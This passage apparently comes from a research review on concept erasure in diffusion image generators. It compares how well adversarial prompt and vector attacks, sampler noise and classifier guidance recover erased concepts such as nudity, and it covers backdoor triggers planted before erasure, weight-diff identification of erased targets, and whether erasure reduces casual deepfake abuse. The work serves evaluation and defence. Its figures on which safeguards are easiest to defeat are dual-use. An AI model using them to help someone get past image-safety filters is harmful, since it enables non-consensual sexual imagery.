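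Chatthee and colleagues ran a new test, in which UnlearnDiffAtk reached 8% and concept inversion 4%. STEREO's claim of robustness has therefore held up against both attacks, but the method also degraded the model's images for ordinary captions. Chatthee and colleagues compared these images with the original model's using CMMD, a score that is lower when the images have changed less. STEREO scored 139.47, compared with 13.94 for ESD and 4.05 for UCE. *SuMa* also reports that STEREO's resistance comes with lower image quality.

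The damage barely shows in *BARRIER*'s table, which reports a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 15.70 for STEREO and 14.13 for the original model. FID compares generated images with real photos, and lower is better. FID and the earlier score measure different things, and the teams may have trained STEREO differently, but either score alone would be misleading.

A model can evidently do very well in ordinary use and still fail badly when somebody deliberately attacks it. Srivatsan and colleagues list RECE among the methods whose developers claim adversarial robustness. In *UnHype*'s table, RECE produces nudity 4.21% of the time without an attack, 9.47% under Ring-A-Bell and 53.08% under UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images from a RECE model with explicit but unoptimised prompts and found nudity in only 1.4%.

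**AEGIS** trains the model against an adversarial version of the concept's name, meant to lie near the centre of all the concept's related meanings. In a preliminary experiment by Li and colleagues, adding this target to the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 64.79% to 5.63%. They report that the full method improves on earlier ones under both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. Chatthee and colleagues re-tested other methods with a learned-vector attack but didn't include AEGIS.

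Nearly all these re-tests come from developers of competing methods, who have less reason to tune a rival's settings than their own. Their results may still be right, but the best evidence would come from a team with no method of its own in the comparison.

### Choices that change the score

How convincing a test is depends partly on the access it gives the attacker. *BARRIER* reports an attack success rate of 0% against AdvUnlearn for Ring-A-Bell and 66.31% for concept inversion. Ring-A-Bell usually relies on the old text encoder, while concept inversion can use the edited one. The first figure may support a claim about an attacker who has only the old encoder, but it is weak evidence about someone who has downloaded the model.

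**The search budget.** Chin and colleagues ran P4D-N on ESD with adversarial prompts of eight, 16 and 32 tokens, which succeeded on 54.85%, 50.65% and 59.00% of the test prompts. At least one length worked on 77.91% of them. If failures at the three lengths had been independent, this would have been about 91%, so the attack does fail repeatedly on some prompts. A developer who tried only one length would have missed about a quarter or more of the prompts that the attack could recover.

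An average over different attacks can hide one that often succeeds. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tests six robust methods with P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk and reports an average alongside the separate rates. If three attacks never succeeded and a fourth succeeded on 60% of prompts, the average would be 15%, but an attacker who ran all four would succeed on 60%.

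**Success on one image or any of several.** Suppose that a prompt has a 10% chance of producing the erased concept in each image. The chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}=1-0.349\approx 65\%$$

If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing the erased concept in each image, it has a 27% chance of producing it at least once in three tries, the number used in Chin and colleagues' tests. Their 50.65% success rate for the P4D-N attack on ESD would require only about a 21% chance per image if all the prompts were equally effective.

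Some prompts usually work better than others, and images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If one prompt in ten always worked and the other nine never did, 10% of images would show the erased concept, and only 10% of prompts would recover it at least once, even with ten tries each. A study therefore needs to report both rates, because readers can't reliably calculate one from the other.

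The same arithmetic affects the baseline, which Chin and colleagues set to zero by screening out prompts that already worked. A prompt with a 10% chance per image of producing the erased concept would pass a three-image screening 73% of the time. If the attack then changed the prompt without making it more effective, it would still have a 27% chance of counting as a success on three new images. Random changes to the prompt, with the same number of tries, are a fairer baseline than zero.

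A test is more convincing if it uses many seeds, because a prompt found with one fixed seed may fail with others. The noise can also affect how strong an erasure method looks. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, training ESD on the worst noise samples, without changing its erasure objective, reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 45.68% to 35.55%. Some of Ring-A-Bell's success on ordinary ESD therefore seems to have depended on unlucky noise as well as on the prompt.

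A claim that a method "leaks under 2%" needs to name the detector, because detectors can give very different rates for the same images. Zhu scored one set of images with three nudity detectors. On models where NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18% of images, a CLIP-based classifier flagged 29% to 99%, and the detectors agreed on individual images only a little more often than chance. The ranking was much more reliable in this test than any of the rates, since all three detectors put RECE first, then ESD, UCE and the original model.

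The detection threshold also matters. Chin and colleagues required a NudeNet score of 0.45 for nudity but a vehicle detector score of 0.7 for cars, so their results are not a fair comparison of the two concepts.

In the test by Chatthee and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 92% of the time on ESD, UCE and MACE, but 26%, 41% and 55% of the prompts, respectively, had already worked without it. They also report the average time per attack, from 7.11 minutes on MACE to 14.74 on STEREO, as a sign of how much effort it takes to attack each model. This is useful to an attacker with a limited budget. But if a search stops at its first success, a model that fails without any attack will also have a short average time, so this measure partly repeats the success rates with and without the attack.

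The choice of test prompts can greatly change how often an erased concept appears, even without an attack. Zhu found nudity in 14.1% of SLD's images with I2P's sexual prompts and in 85.5% with explicit prompts. The original model's rate on the explicit prompts was 88.2%, so SLD had almost no effect on them. RECE's rate was 1.4% on both sets.

A convincing test measures image quality as well as resistance to attack, because a model that produced only grey noise would resist every attack. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied ESD to the text encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to 3.52%, but FID (lower is better) rose to 59.10 from the original model's 16.70. For churches, AdvUnlearn and another method, Scissorhands, both held the attack's success rate to 6%, but AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.06 and Scissorhands' was 68.02.

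FID on everyday captions can still miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. Chatthee and colleagues also compare images of other celebrities after erasing one, and other painters' styles after erasing a style. Saha and colleagues found that erasure can move an object's attributes to something else in the picture, which a score averaged over thousands of ordinary images might not reveal.

### A reporting standard

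A developer who claims that an erasure method is robust should do the following:

1. Say what the attacker can see and change, and limit the claim to that attacker.
2. Search the finished model with at least one prompt attack and one learned-vector attack, and adapt at least one of them to the defence. If the method acts during sampling, repeat the search with it switched off.
3. Report success before and after the attack, with the original model's rates on the same inputs. Include random changes that get as many tries as the attack.
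4. State the search budget and what counts as a success. Test across many seeds, report the share of images as well as prompts, and give the combined success of all attacks instead of their average.
5. Name the detector, its threshold and the categories it counts, then rescore the images with a second detector that played no part in the search.
6. Give the sample size and a confidence interval. No successes in 50 images is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, while none in 1,500 puts the limit near 0.2%.
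7. Measure the damage to ordinary images and to closely related concepts.

*DSS* (2026), which presents a defence that steers prompts away from erased concepts, meets the first requirement well. It limits its claims to attackers who can change only the prompt and no other part of the system. It also tests three levels of attack: ordinary prompts, public adversarial benchmarks, and prompts written with knowledge of the defence. The third level meets part of the second requirement.

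Published benchmarks cover other parts of the list. EraseBench and SEE compare erased models with the original and measure side effects, but they use ordinary prompts and don't search for adversarial ones. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark adds Ring-A-Bell and checks how accurate its image judge is, but Ring-A-Bell doesn't use the erased model to search for prompts. M-ErasureBench does search against the erased model, using learned vectors and latents. The suite by Lu and colleagues combines attacks with other probes, examines what the model generates in place of the concept, and tests unrelated concepts.

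Zhu's sampling test is the strongest on seeds, detectors and confidence intervals, with 1,500 images per model, but it only measures what the model generates without an attack. None of these tests appears to meet every criterion. A developer could meet most of them by combining M-ErasureBench's attacks with Zhu's sampling. The adaptive attack would still be missing, because a benchmark can't include an attack designed for a defence that doesn't exist yet.

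## Does erasure remove a capability or only hide it?

Most erasure methods that researchers have tested hide a concept more than they remove it. A few come closer to removing it, but they also make the model worse at generating other things, and nobody has separated the two effects well enough to say how complete the removal is.

A fair way to judge whether erasure has removed a concept is to compare the erased model with one that never learned it. Erasure has removed churches if the erased model needs as much help from the input to draw one as a model trained without churches would. If it needs much less, erasure has only suppressed them. Requiring that no input can produce the concept would be too strict, because no image generator could pass. A user can always supply a latent that already holds the finished picture.

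Lu and colleagues ask whether ideal erasure of Van Gogh should also remove related painters such as Edvard Munch. By this standard it should not, because a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings would still have been trained on Munch's and should still be able to imitate them.

### What each reading predicts

Pham and colleagues hypothesize that erasure suppresses a concept by filtering inputs. The erased model would stop responding to the concept's name and similar wording, while the parts of the network that form the picture would stay mostly unchanged. If so, inputs very different from the name should still produce the concept, a little help from outside the prompt should make recovery much easier, and erasure should barely affect pictures of unrelated things. If erasure instead removes the concept, a recovery attack should succeed only when the input carries enough information to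 produce, for example, a church in a model never trained on images of churches.

One successful attack is enough to show that something survived erasure, provided the input could not have supplied the concept by itself. A failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing within its budget.

Failed attacks can still be evidence that a concept is gone if the attack's success rate on surviving concepts is known. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model still has the concept of churches after erasure, and that the attack finds a surviving concept 60% of the time and never succeeds when the concept is gone. One failure lowers the developer's confidence to 78%, and three independent failures lower it to 37%. But real attacks share objectives and starting points, so they tend to fail together, and nobody has measured how often they find a surviving concept.

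Chinmay Hegde, who worked with Pham on the 2023 study, holds that once a model has learned a concept, it is virtually impossible to remove it fully. This claim makes sense only if it is about removing one concept while keeping the others, because overwriting every weight with random numbers would remove them all.

### Two ways to stop drawing churches

Lu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proposed two models of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, erasure disturbs the guidance that steers the picture towards the concept. In destruction-based removal, it lowers the likelihood that the generator assigns to pictures of the concept under any prompt.

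Bayes' rule shows where the two differ. For a latent $z$ and a prompt $c$,

$$\nabla_z\log p(z\mid c)=\nabla_z\log p(z)+\nabla_z\log p(c\mid z)$$

Each gradient is a direction to move the latent, and the denoiser's noise predictions estimate these directions up to sign and scale. The first term on the right corresponds to the prediction without a prompt, and the second to the guidance bracket. Destruction changes the first term, while avoidance changes the second.

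In a toy model with invented numbers, 1% of the pictures generated without a prompt show churches, 1% show castles and 98% show other things. The prompt "church" multiplies the weight of churches by 1,000 and that of castles by 200, because castles look somewhat similar. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Avoidance sets both multipliers to 1. Destruction keeps the multipliers but cuts the unprompted share of churches from 1% to 0.0001%.

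| Output for the prompt "church" | Church | Castle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| After avoidance | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| After destruction | 0.03% | 67% | 33% |

Suppose an attacker finds a vector with the original multipliers. Churches return to 77% of the output in the avoidance model but stay at 0.03% in the destruction model. To raise them to half of the destruction model's output, the attacker would need a vector that favors churches about 3,000 times as strongly.

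The two edited models also fail differently when given a plain prompt for a church. The avoidance model produces varied pictures because the prompt no longer selects a subject, while most of the destruction model's pictures show castles. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call such a substitute a "memory sink" in an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?* They generated 25 pictures per erased concept and measured the spread of their CLIP encodings. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent substitute, while the two ESD variants produced a more varied set.

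They also checked whether the substitutes had existed before erasure, by learning a vector for each one on the original model and generating 100 pictures from each vector. The original model produced the substitutes consistently, which shows that it could draw them, but not that they were already the nearest neighbours of the erased concepts.

### Testing the two models

In the main study, Lu and colleagues tested the same seven erasure methods and 13 concepts with UnlearnDiffAtk and several probes that don't change the prompt, in addition to the textual inversion compared earlier. They generated over 100,000 images in all.

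In the inpainting test, the team blanked out a square in the middle of a picture of the erased concept and had each of the seven erased models fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These rates are weak evidence that the concept survived erasure, because the square was only 225 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide picture, so the classifier could still see 81% of the original picture.

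CLIP scores are more informative here because the team calculated them only on the filled square. The original model scored 29.5. The erased models scored from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, which is in the expected direction. But ESD-u, supposedly an avoidance method, scored 23.9, below gradient ascent at 24.8 and task vectors at 25.9. These later scores don't support the workshop paper's finding that destruction-based methods were significantly worse at inpainting.

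In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 sampling steps, and the erased model finishes the picture from the resulting latent. After five steps, the latent is still mostly noise but already contains a rough layout.

**Added noise.** The third probe changes only the sampler. In simplified notation, each step becomes

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{\left|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\epsilon_\theta+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\xi$$

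where $\hat z_0$ is the model's current estimate of the finished latent, $\epsilon_\theta$ is its noise prediction, $\xi$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the usual amount of it. With $\eta=0$ the sampler is deterministic, and with $\eta=1$ it is an ordinary random sampler. Lu and colleagues went up to 1.85. As long as the quantity inside the bars is positive, the noise variance then exceeds what the schedule prescribes by $\eta(\eta-1)\sigma_t^2$, or about $1.57\,\sigma_t^2$, so the denoiser keeps receiving latents that are noisier than it expects. The idea is that an erased model steers away from churches along a narrow path, and that enough shaking will sometimes throw the latent back into church territory.

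The theoretical argument for this assumes that traces of the concept remain, and it shows only that the chance of recovery is above zero. Gaussian noise has some tiny chance of producing any latent, so the same would be true of a model that had never learned churches.

For classifier guidance, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect the erased concept in noisy latents. At each sampling step, they moved the latent in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence that the concept was present. In the toy model, this guidance replaces the multiplier that avoidance removed.

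The table shows the percentage of images that a separate classifier assigned to the erased concept. The last two columns, and the noise figures for RECE, STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent, come from a third-party summary of the conference version. These figures are slightly less trustworthy, although the summary's figures for the other probes match those of Lu and colleagues.

| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | After 5 steps by the original | After 10 steps | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise |
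|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| RECE | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| ESD-u | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | – | – |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Task vectors | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The completion results are the best evidence that UCE and ESD-x suppress concepts rather than remove them. The UCE model drew the erased concept for 4.4% of prompts on its own, but for 42.7% when the original model ran the first tenth of the denoising steps. The latents from those steps may already have contained some of the concept, but they were not enough without a model that could complete it, since the gradient-ascent model received latents from the same source and finished only 1.1% of them as the erased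 concept.

Classifier guidance is open to a similar objection, since the classifier was trained on pictures of the concept and adds some of that information at every step. Gradient ascent is again a useful comparison, at 3.7%. With guidance and noise together, UCE produced erased concepts in 75.6% of images, about as often as unrelated ones (75.0%).

The noise results are weaker than they look. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions with different settings and had CLIP pick the one that best matched the concept. On UCE, this raised the rate at which the erased concept appeared only from 16.9% with an ordinary random sampler to 21.9%, and they don't say whether the ordinary sampler also got 24 tries. More notably, ESD-u drew the erased concept 13% of the time with the ordinary random sampler, though it rarely did so with the deterministic one. A developer who tests with only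 one sampler could therefore underestimate how often the concept will appear for people who use another.

In one example, the noise probe recovered a church where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed. Lu and colleagues report on their project page that this happened particularly with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, but they show only sample pictures and give no success rate for churches. Still, Pham and colleagues had recovered churches from UCE and ESD models more than 80% of the time with a learned vector, so these models could clearly draw churches, and the two failed attacks had just not found an input that worked.

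### Which methods came closest to removal?

Gradient ascent came closest to removing the capability. Apart from inpainting, no probe recovered the erased concept in more than 6.5% of its images. UnlearnDiffAtk reached that rate, while textual inversion reached only 0.6%, so even with gradient ascent, textual inversion understated what the model could still draw.

STEREO resisted every attack except those that used ten steps from the original model or combined guidance with noise. Task vectors are harder to classify because two attacks gave different results. Textual inversion succeeded 6.2% of the time, which suggests removal, but classifier guidance succeeded 30.2% of the time, which makes task vectors look much more like RECE.

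All three methods did the most damage to unrelated concepts in the earlier comparison. When Lu and colleagues erased Van Gogh, for example, gradient ascent and STEREO did the most harm to pictures of churches and to Picasso's style. The team had already limited gradient ascent to 60 training steps for most concepts, and to ten for English springers and garbage trucks, because longer training is known to ruin the model.

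General damage could therefore be mistaken for removal. The table lists the seven methods from most to least textual inversion success, and the values in both completion columns fall in the same order. Ranking the models by how well they draw unrelated things gives almost the same order, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped.

However, while the gradient-ascent model drew unrelated things about 30% less often than the UCE model, it drew the erased concept 97% less often after five steps of help. Evenly spread damage wouldn't produce that gap, so gradient ascent seems to have damaged the erased concept much more than the others. A simple check would be to run textual inversion on a model with churches erased and look for golf balls. If the search still found them easily, its failure to find churches would be stronger evidence that erasure had removed that concept.

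Lu and colleagues also infer the two categories from how the models behave. They never measure the unconditional likelihood that is supposed to separate the categories, and nobody knows how to calculate it exactly. The gradient-ascent training used captioned pictures, so it must also have changed how the model responds to prompts. Lu and colleagues themselves say that the division is not absolute.

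UCE, ESD-x and RECE fit Hegde's claim well. They preserve other concepts, and the erased ones can be recovered by several routes. Gradient ascent and STEREO are possible counterexamples, but a concept may remain even when probes fail to recover it. The results support a narrower claim, that among these seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the three that best resisted textual inversion also did the most harm elsewhere. Gradient ascent is a crude method, and the harm it does doesn't show that a better method would have to do as much. Seven examples aren't enough to support "virtually impossible", which also covers methods nobody has invented yet.

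### What the edit gives away

TRACER, the method that Deng and colleagues use to identify erased concepts, needs only the weights from before and after the edit. The simplified UCE edit, with one erased vector $c$ and one replacement $c_*$, shows why this is enough. The edit changes the weight matrix by

$$\Delta W=\frac{W^{\mathrm{old}}(c_*-c)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

and multiplying the transpose of this change by the change itself gives

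$$\Delta W^\top\Delta W=k\,cc^\top$$

where $k$ is a positive number. Only one direction is left, and it is the encoding of the erased word. The edit has in effect written "church" into the weights.

Real edits touch many matrices and often several concepts, so TRACER combines the products into an overall footprint $G$ and scores a set of candidate words $S$ by how much of it they cover:

$$\phi(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

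Here $P_S$ projects onto the space that the words' encodings span, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one word and a footprint with one direction, the score is the squared cosine similarity. If "chapel" has a similarity of 0.7 to the erased "church" and "castle" has 0.6, they cover 49% and 36% of the footprint, while "church" covers all of it. TRACER also dampens directions that many words share, so that these don't raise every word's score. It then repeatedly adds the word that covers the most of the remaining footprint, and it infers the number of erased concepts from the point at which the best remaining word stops standing out.

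On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this identified the exact set of erased objects in 94% to 100% of models for each of 12 erasure methods. It did about as well on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Deng and colleagues left out settings with more concepts than a method could stably erase, such as more than five for ESD.

The more obvious approach, comparing images from before and after the erasure, did far worse. With five concepts erased by ESD and a list of 1,000 names, it found 16.2% of the targets even when given the number of targets, partly because erasure also changes images of things that nobody meant to erase.

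TRACER can identify which concept a developer tried to erase, but not how much of it survived. A method that completely removed churches would also have to change the weights in some way aimed at churches, so TRACER's success is not evidence that erasure only hides a concept. TRACER identified single concepts erased by STEREO and AdvUnlearn every time, just as it did for UCE, although STEREO is far harder to attack.

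The leak matters most when the list of targets is sensitive. A provider that erases certain people's faces to protect their privacy may reveal their names to anyone who has both sets of weights.

### A route planted before erasure

A developer who erases a concept usually starts from somebody else's model, which may have been tampered with. *Erased but Not Forgotten: How Backdoors Compromise Concept Erasure* (ICML 2026) describes an attack in which someone secretly ties a harmless-looking trigger, such as an unusual word, to a concept before the developer erases it. The study tests several versions of the attack, on celebrities, objects and explicit material, and finds that current erasure methods often stop the concept's ordinary name from producing it but leave the trigger working.

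This is expected if erasure works by filtering inputs. An edit like UCE's should have little effect on a trigger whose encoding barely overlaps with that of the erased name, so an attacker can use such a trigger to produce churches as long as the denoiser can still generate them.

This is good evidence that a model can pass every test based on a concept's name and still produce the concept. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the attacker built the route to the concept and could put it where erasure wouldn't reach. In an untouched Stable Diffusion model, the routes come from ordinary training and may lie closer to the name, where an edit is more likely to affect them. Planting the trigger also trains the model further on the concept, which might make the concept harder to erase.

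Planted triggers could still help researchers interpret failed attacks. A researcher who plants one knows that a working route exists after erasure. Running concept inversion or UnlearnDiffAtk on that model, without revealing the trigger, would measure how often the search finds a route known to exist. The result would replace the invented 60% in the earlier calculation, though only for planted routes.

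### Is removal a matter of degree?

If a concept counts as fully removed when the erased model needs as much help to produce it as a model that never learned it, then removal can be partial. One could then measure an erasure by how much information or effort it takes to undo, instead of asking whether the concept is "really" gone.

Bits of information give a rough common scale for comparing attacks. Picking one option out of $N$ supplies at most $\log_2N$ bits, so choosing the best of 24 images supplies under five bits and choosing the best of 8,000 prompts about 13. If a prompt has a chance $p$ of producing the concept in each image, a user needs about $1/p$ tries, or $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of selection. Three or five well-chosen tokens supply more, and a learned vector may supply far more than that. An erasure that can be undone with five bits is much shallower than one that thousands of bits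 don't undo.

When prompted with only the concept's name, ESD-u and gradient ascent performed almost equally well. They drew the erased concept in 1.0% and 0.6% of images, or 6.6 and 7.4 bits if every prompt has the same chance of producing it. But when the original model ran five of the steps, the concept came back in 32.5% of ESD-u's images and only 1.1% of gradient ascent's. The failure rate on the name is therefore a very poor measure of how deeply a method erases a concept.

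A single number may not be enough to describe how deeply a concept has been erased either. Against RECE, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 7.2% of the time, but textual inversion succeeded 58.2% of the time. Task vectors did slightly worse than RECE against UnlearnDiffAtk and far better against textual inversion. If one number were enough, the same method should have resisted both attacks better. Different search budgets might explain some of this, but it seems more likely that an erasure can resist one kind of attack well and another poorly. A developer would then have to report how much effort each kind of attack takes, and the easiest would matter most to an attacker.

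The effort needed to recover a concept is easier to observe than information, but it depends on the tools available. A better search algorithm would make the same erasure look shallower, even with the weights unchanged. Retraining is another way to measure effort, and often little retraining is needed. Weng and colleagues cite George and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a few samples can revive erased concepts.

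Lu and colleagues' last probe bears on whether erasure is gradual. They stopped each method at several strengths and prompted the model for the concept each time. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept degraded continuously, as one would expect if training was gradually removing it. With ESD, they report, the change was more abrupt, and varied images replaced the concept. This is consistent with the prompt ceasing to work at some point while the model retains the underlying knowledge. It therefore makes sense to describe the first two methods as removing a concept by degrees, but greater erasure strength in ESD may mostly increase how far a prompt must be from the concept's name to recover it.

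## Does erasure that can be attacked still reduce misuse by casual users?

Erasure probably still reduces misuse by casual users, as long as they give up when a request fails instead of moving to another tool. Recovery attacks are a limited threat to this benefit, because anyone able to run one can usually get a model with nothing erased. There are no field data on how many people give up, so any estimate of the benefit depends on assumptions.

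### Three kinds of user

A plain user types a request for the erased concept and accepts the result. A persistent user rewords the request or tries a new seed. A determined user attacks the erased model or switches to a different one. The search times in the table come from the tests described earlier, and the other entries are rough estimates.

| User | Skill | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
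| Plain | Typing a request | Seconds | A phone |
| Persistent | Rewording a request | Minutes | A phone |
| Determined, attacks the erased model | Running research code | 9 to 35 minutes of search per prompt, after setup | A workstation graphics card |
| Determined, runs the original model | Installing an image generator | An hour or so once, then seconds per image | A gaming PC |

If the original, unerased model is public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, someone with the equipment and skill to run UnlearnDiffAtk could probably get that model running before the attack found a handful of prompts. An attack makes more sense if the developer erased the concept before release and never published the original.

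Switching tools also takes less skill than it used to. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) notes that the face-swapping software used in earlier online communities required a lot of technical skill. Applied Social Media Lab (2026) cites a 2025 study in which searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to tools for making fake intimate images within the first 20 results. A casual user who is refused by one model may therefore find an unprotected one without learning how image generators work.

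### What happens to a plain request

One argument that erasure still reduces casual misuse is that it works well when nobody attacks it. In Pham and colleagues' 2023 study, all seven erasure methods made the erased objects much rarer on average when the prompt simply named them.

Hsu and colleagues' unaltered nudity prompts succeeded 50 times out of 95 (52.63%) on the original model and 12 times (12.63%) after erasure with ESD, a 76% reduction. With so few prompts, the true rate for ESD could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%.

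FMN and AC did much worse on the same prompts, and someone who wants a nude picture will probably use a more direct prompt than these. On Zhu's explicit prompts, RECE still worked well but SLD had almost no effect. So erasure could reduce misuse by casual users a lot or hardly at all, depending on which method the developer picked.

### An illustration with an invented mix of users

Suppose that 10,000 people each try once to get a nude picture. Of these, 90% are casual users, and 10% are determined users with prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which needs only a copy of the text encoder. The 90/10 split is invented, but Hsu and colleagues measured the success rates of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, which were 93.68% on the original model and 35.79% on ESD.

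| Scenario | Successes, 9,000 plain users | Successes, 1,000 determined users | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 4,737 | 937 | 5,674 | – |
| ESD, determined users attack it | 1,137 | 358 | 1,495 | 74% |
| ESD, determined users take the original model | 1,137 | 937 | 2,074 | 63% |

The reduction stays large when the determined users leave, because they are few. It would fall to 27% if plain and determined users were evenly split, and to about a quarter if the split stayed at 90/10 but each determined user made ten pictures for every one a plain user made.

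Once the determined users have the original model, the attack success rate on ESD no longer affects the total. An erasure method that no input could defeat would raise the reduction from 63% to 83%, entirely by blocking the plain requests that still get past ESD. The no-attack rate therefore matters more than UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to a developer who cares mainly about casual misuse of a model like this.

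Retries weaken the result. If each new image gave a plain user an independent 12.63% chance of success, 49% of plain users would succeed at least once in five tries and 74% in ten, compared with nearly all of them on the original model. Erasure would then reduce the number of plain users who get a picture by 50% after five tries and 26% after ten, down from 76% after one.

The independence assumption is too pessimistic for someone who repeats one prompt, but less so for someone who rewords it each time. Even so, an erased model would produce 76% fewer such pictures for the same number of tries. Whether to count pictures or successful users depends on the harm, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one picture.

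Plain users can succeed without any effort if others share adversarial prompts with them. If a prompt worked every time and reached 46% of plain users, the group would succeed as often on ESD as it had on the original model with ordinary prompts. Few published prompts are that reliable across seeds, but people would presumably share the best ones.

Good evidence shows that people share tools of this kind. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that, within months of the first Stable Diffusion release, communities were exchanging ways around its safety measures and sharing modified models. ASIS International's *Researchers* cites an Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 deepfake tools on one platform, with almost 15 million downloads since 2022. These are mostly models rather than recovery prompts, but prompts are even easier to share.

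Some people ask others to generate images for them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) classifies forum users and includes both people who request finished images and people who make them on request. Erasing a concept from the model the requester would have used does nothing to stop these requests from being filled.

The benefit of erasure may depend most on how many plain users switch to another tool. When determined users take the original model, erasure prevents 3,600 successes, an overall reduction of 63%. If half of the people behind those prevented successes found another tool that worked, the reduction would fall to 32%. That drop is much larger than the one from 74% to 63% when determined users take the original model instead of attacking ESD.

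### What people ask for

The best recent evidence on what users type comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports its tests on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and host browser demos called "Spaces". AI Forensics gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

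The team also put up image-editing Spaces of its own, which logged requests but returned only an error message. In a week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual, and the team checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded image, or about 61% of all submissions. The report classes 6.7% of the sexual requests as targeting a minor.

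Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such Spaces, because they didn't advertise theirs as sexual. But it could also be too high, since an unfamiliar Space might attract people whom better-known services had already turned away.

The mix of plain, persistent and determined users can't be worked out from the log, because AI Forensics kept no account details or device identifiers. Ten requests could have come from ten people or from one person rewording the same request. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports that many of the requests were direct, but the service hadn't refused users anything, so they had no reason to be indirect. The benefit of erasure depends on what people do after their first attempt fails, which these requests don't show.

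Surveys give some idea of motive. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, surveyed adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% of the 7,231 respondents said they had created, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. Creators most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, but 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation. The breakdown by motive is rough because 3.2% of the sample is only about 230 people.

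Infobae, a news site, describes a study that Google released in July 2026 on internet users in the same three countries. It is probably the same survey or another analysis of its data, since Umbach works at Google. Among people who admitted making AI nudes, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. The study concluded that mandatory safeguards can deter some of this abuse by acting as a technical barrier.

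That conclusion is plausible, because someone who is idly curious has less reason to persist than someone who wants revenge. But people aren't always honest about their motives, and "experimenting with the technology" could include trying several tools until one works. Neither AI Forensics nor the survey tested erased models, so neither shows how people respond when erasure makes a request fail.

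Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, offers a stronger hint that convenience matters. In December 2025, X began letting users edit photos by asking Grok in a public reply. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days. Undressing apps had existed since at least 2017, but users had to find them. The easier process may have drawn in people who had never used those apps, but nobody counted how many of these users had made such images before, so it isn't clear how much of the activity was new.

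KSL's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* reports that Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. One user persisted by immediately asking for a more revealing version, but did so after getting a picture, not after a refusal. Erasing nudity from the model might not have stopped many of these pictures, because people in bikinis aren't nude.

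Developers can erase a celebrity's name, but a model has usually never learned a private person's name. Only 3.6% of requests to AI Forensics' Spaces involved recognisable individuals, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that non-celebrities made up 55.78% of the targets in the material it studied on the message board 4chan. Erasing famous faces would leave most of these people unprotected. Erasing nudity would be more relevant, but editing tools also start from an uploaded photo, so results for text prompts may not carry over to them.

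### Hosted services and released weights

Erasure is most likely to help on a hosted service, where the provider runs the model and users can't change it or its sampler. The provider can limit retries and block a prompt once it starts to spread. It can also change the service for everyone at once, as X did when it restricted Grok's photo editing to paying users.

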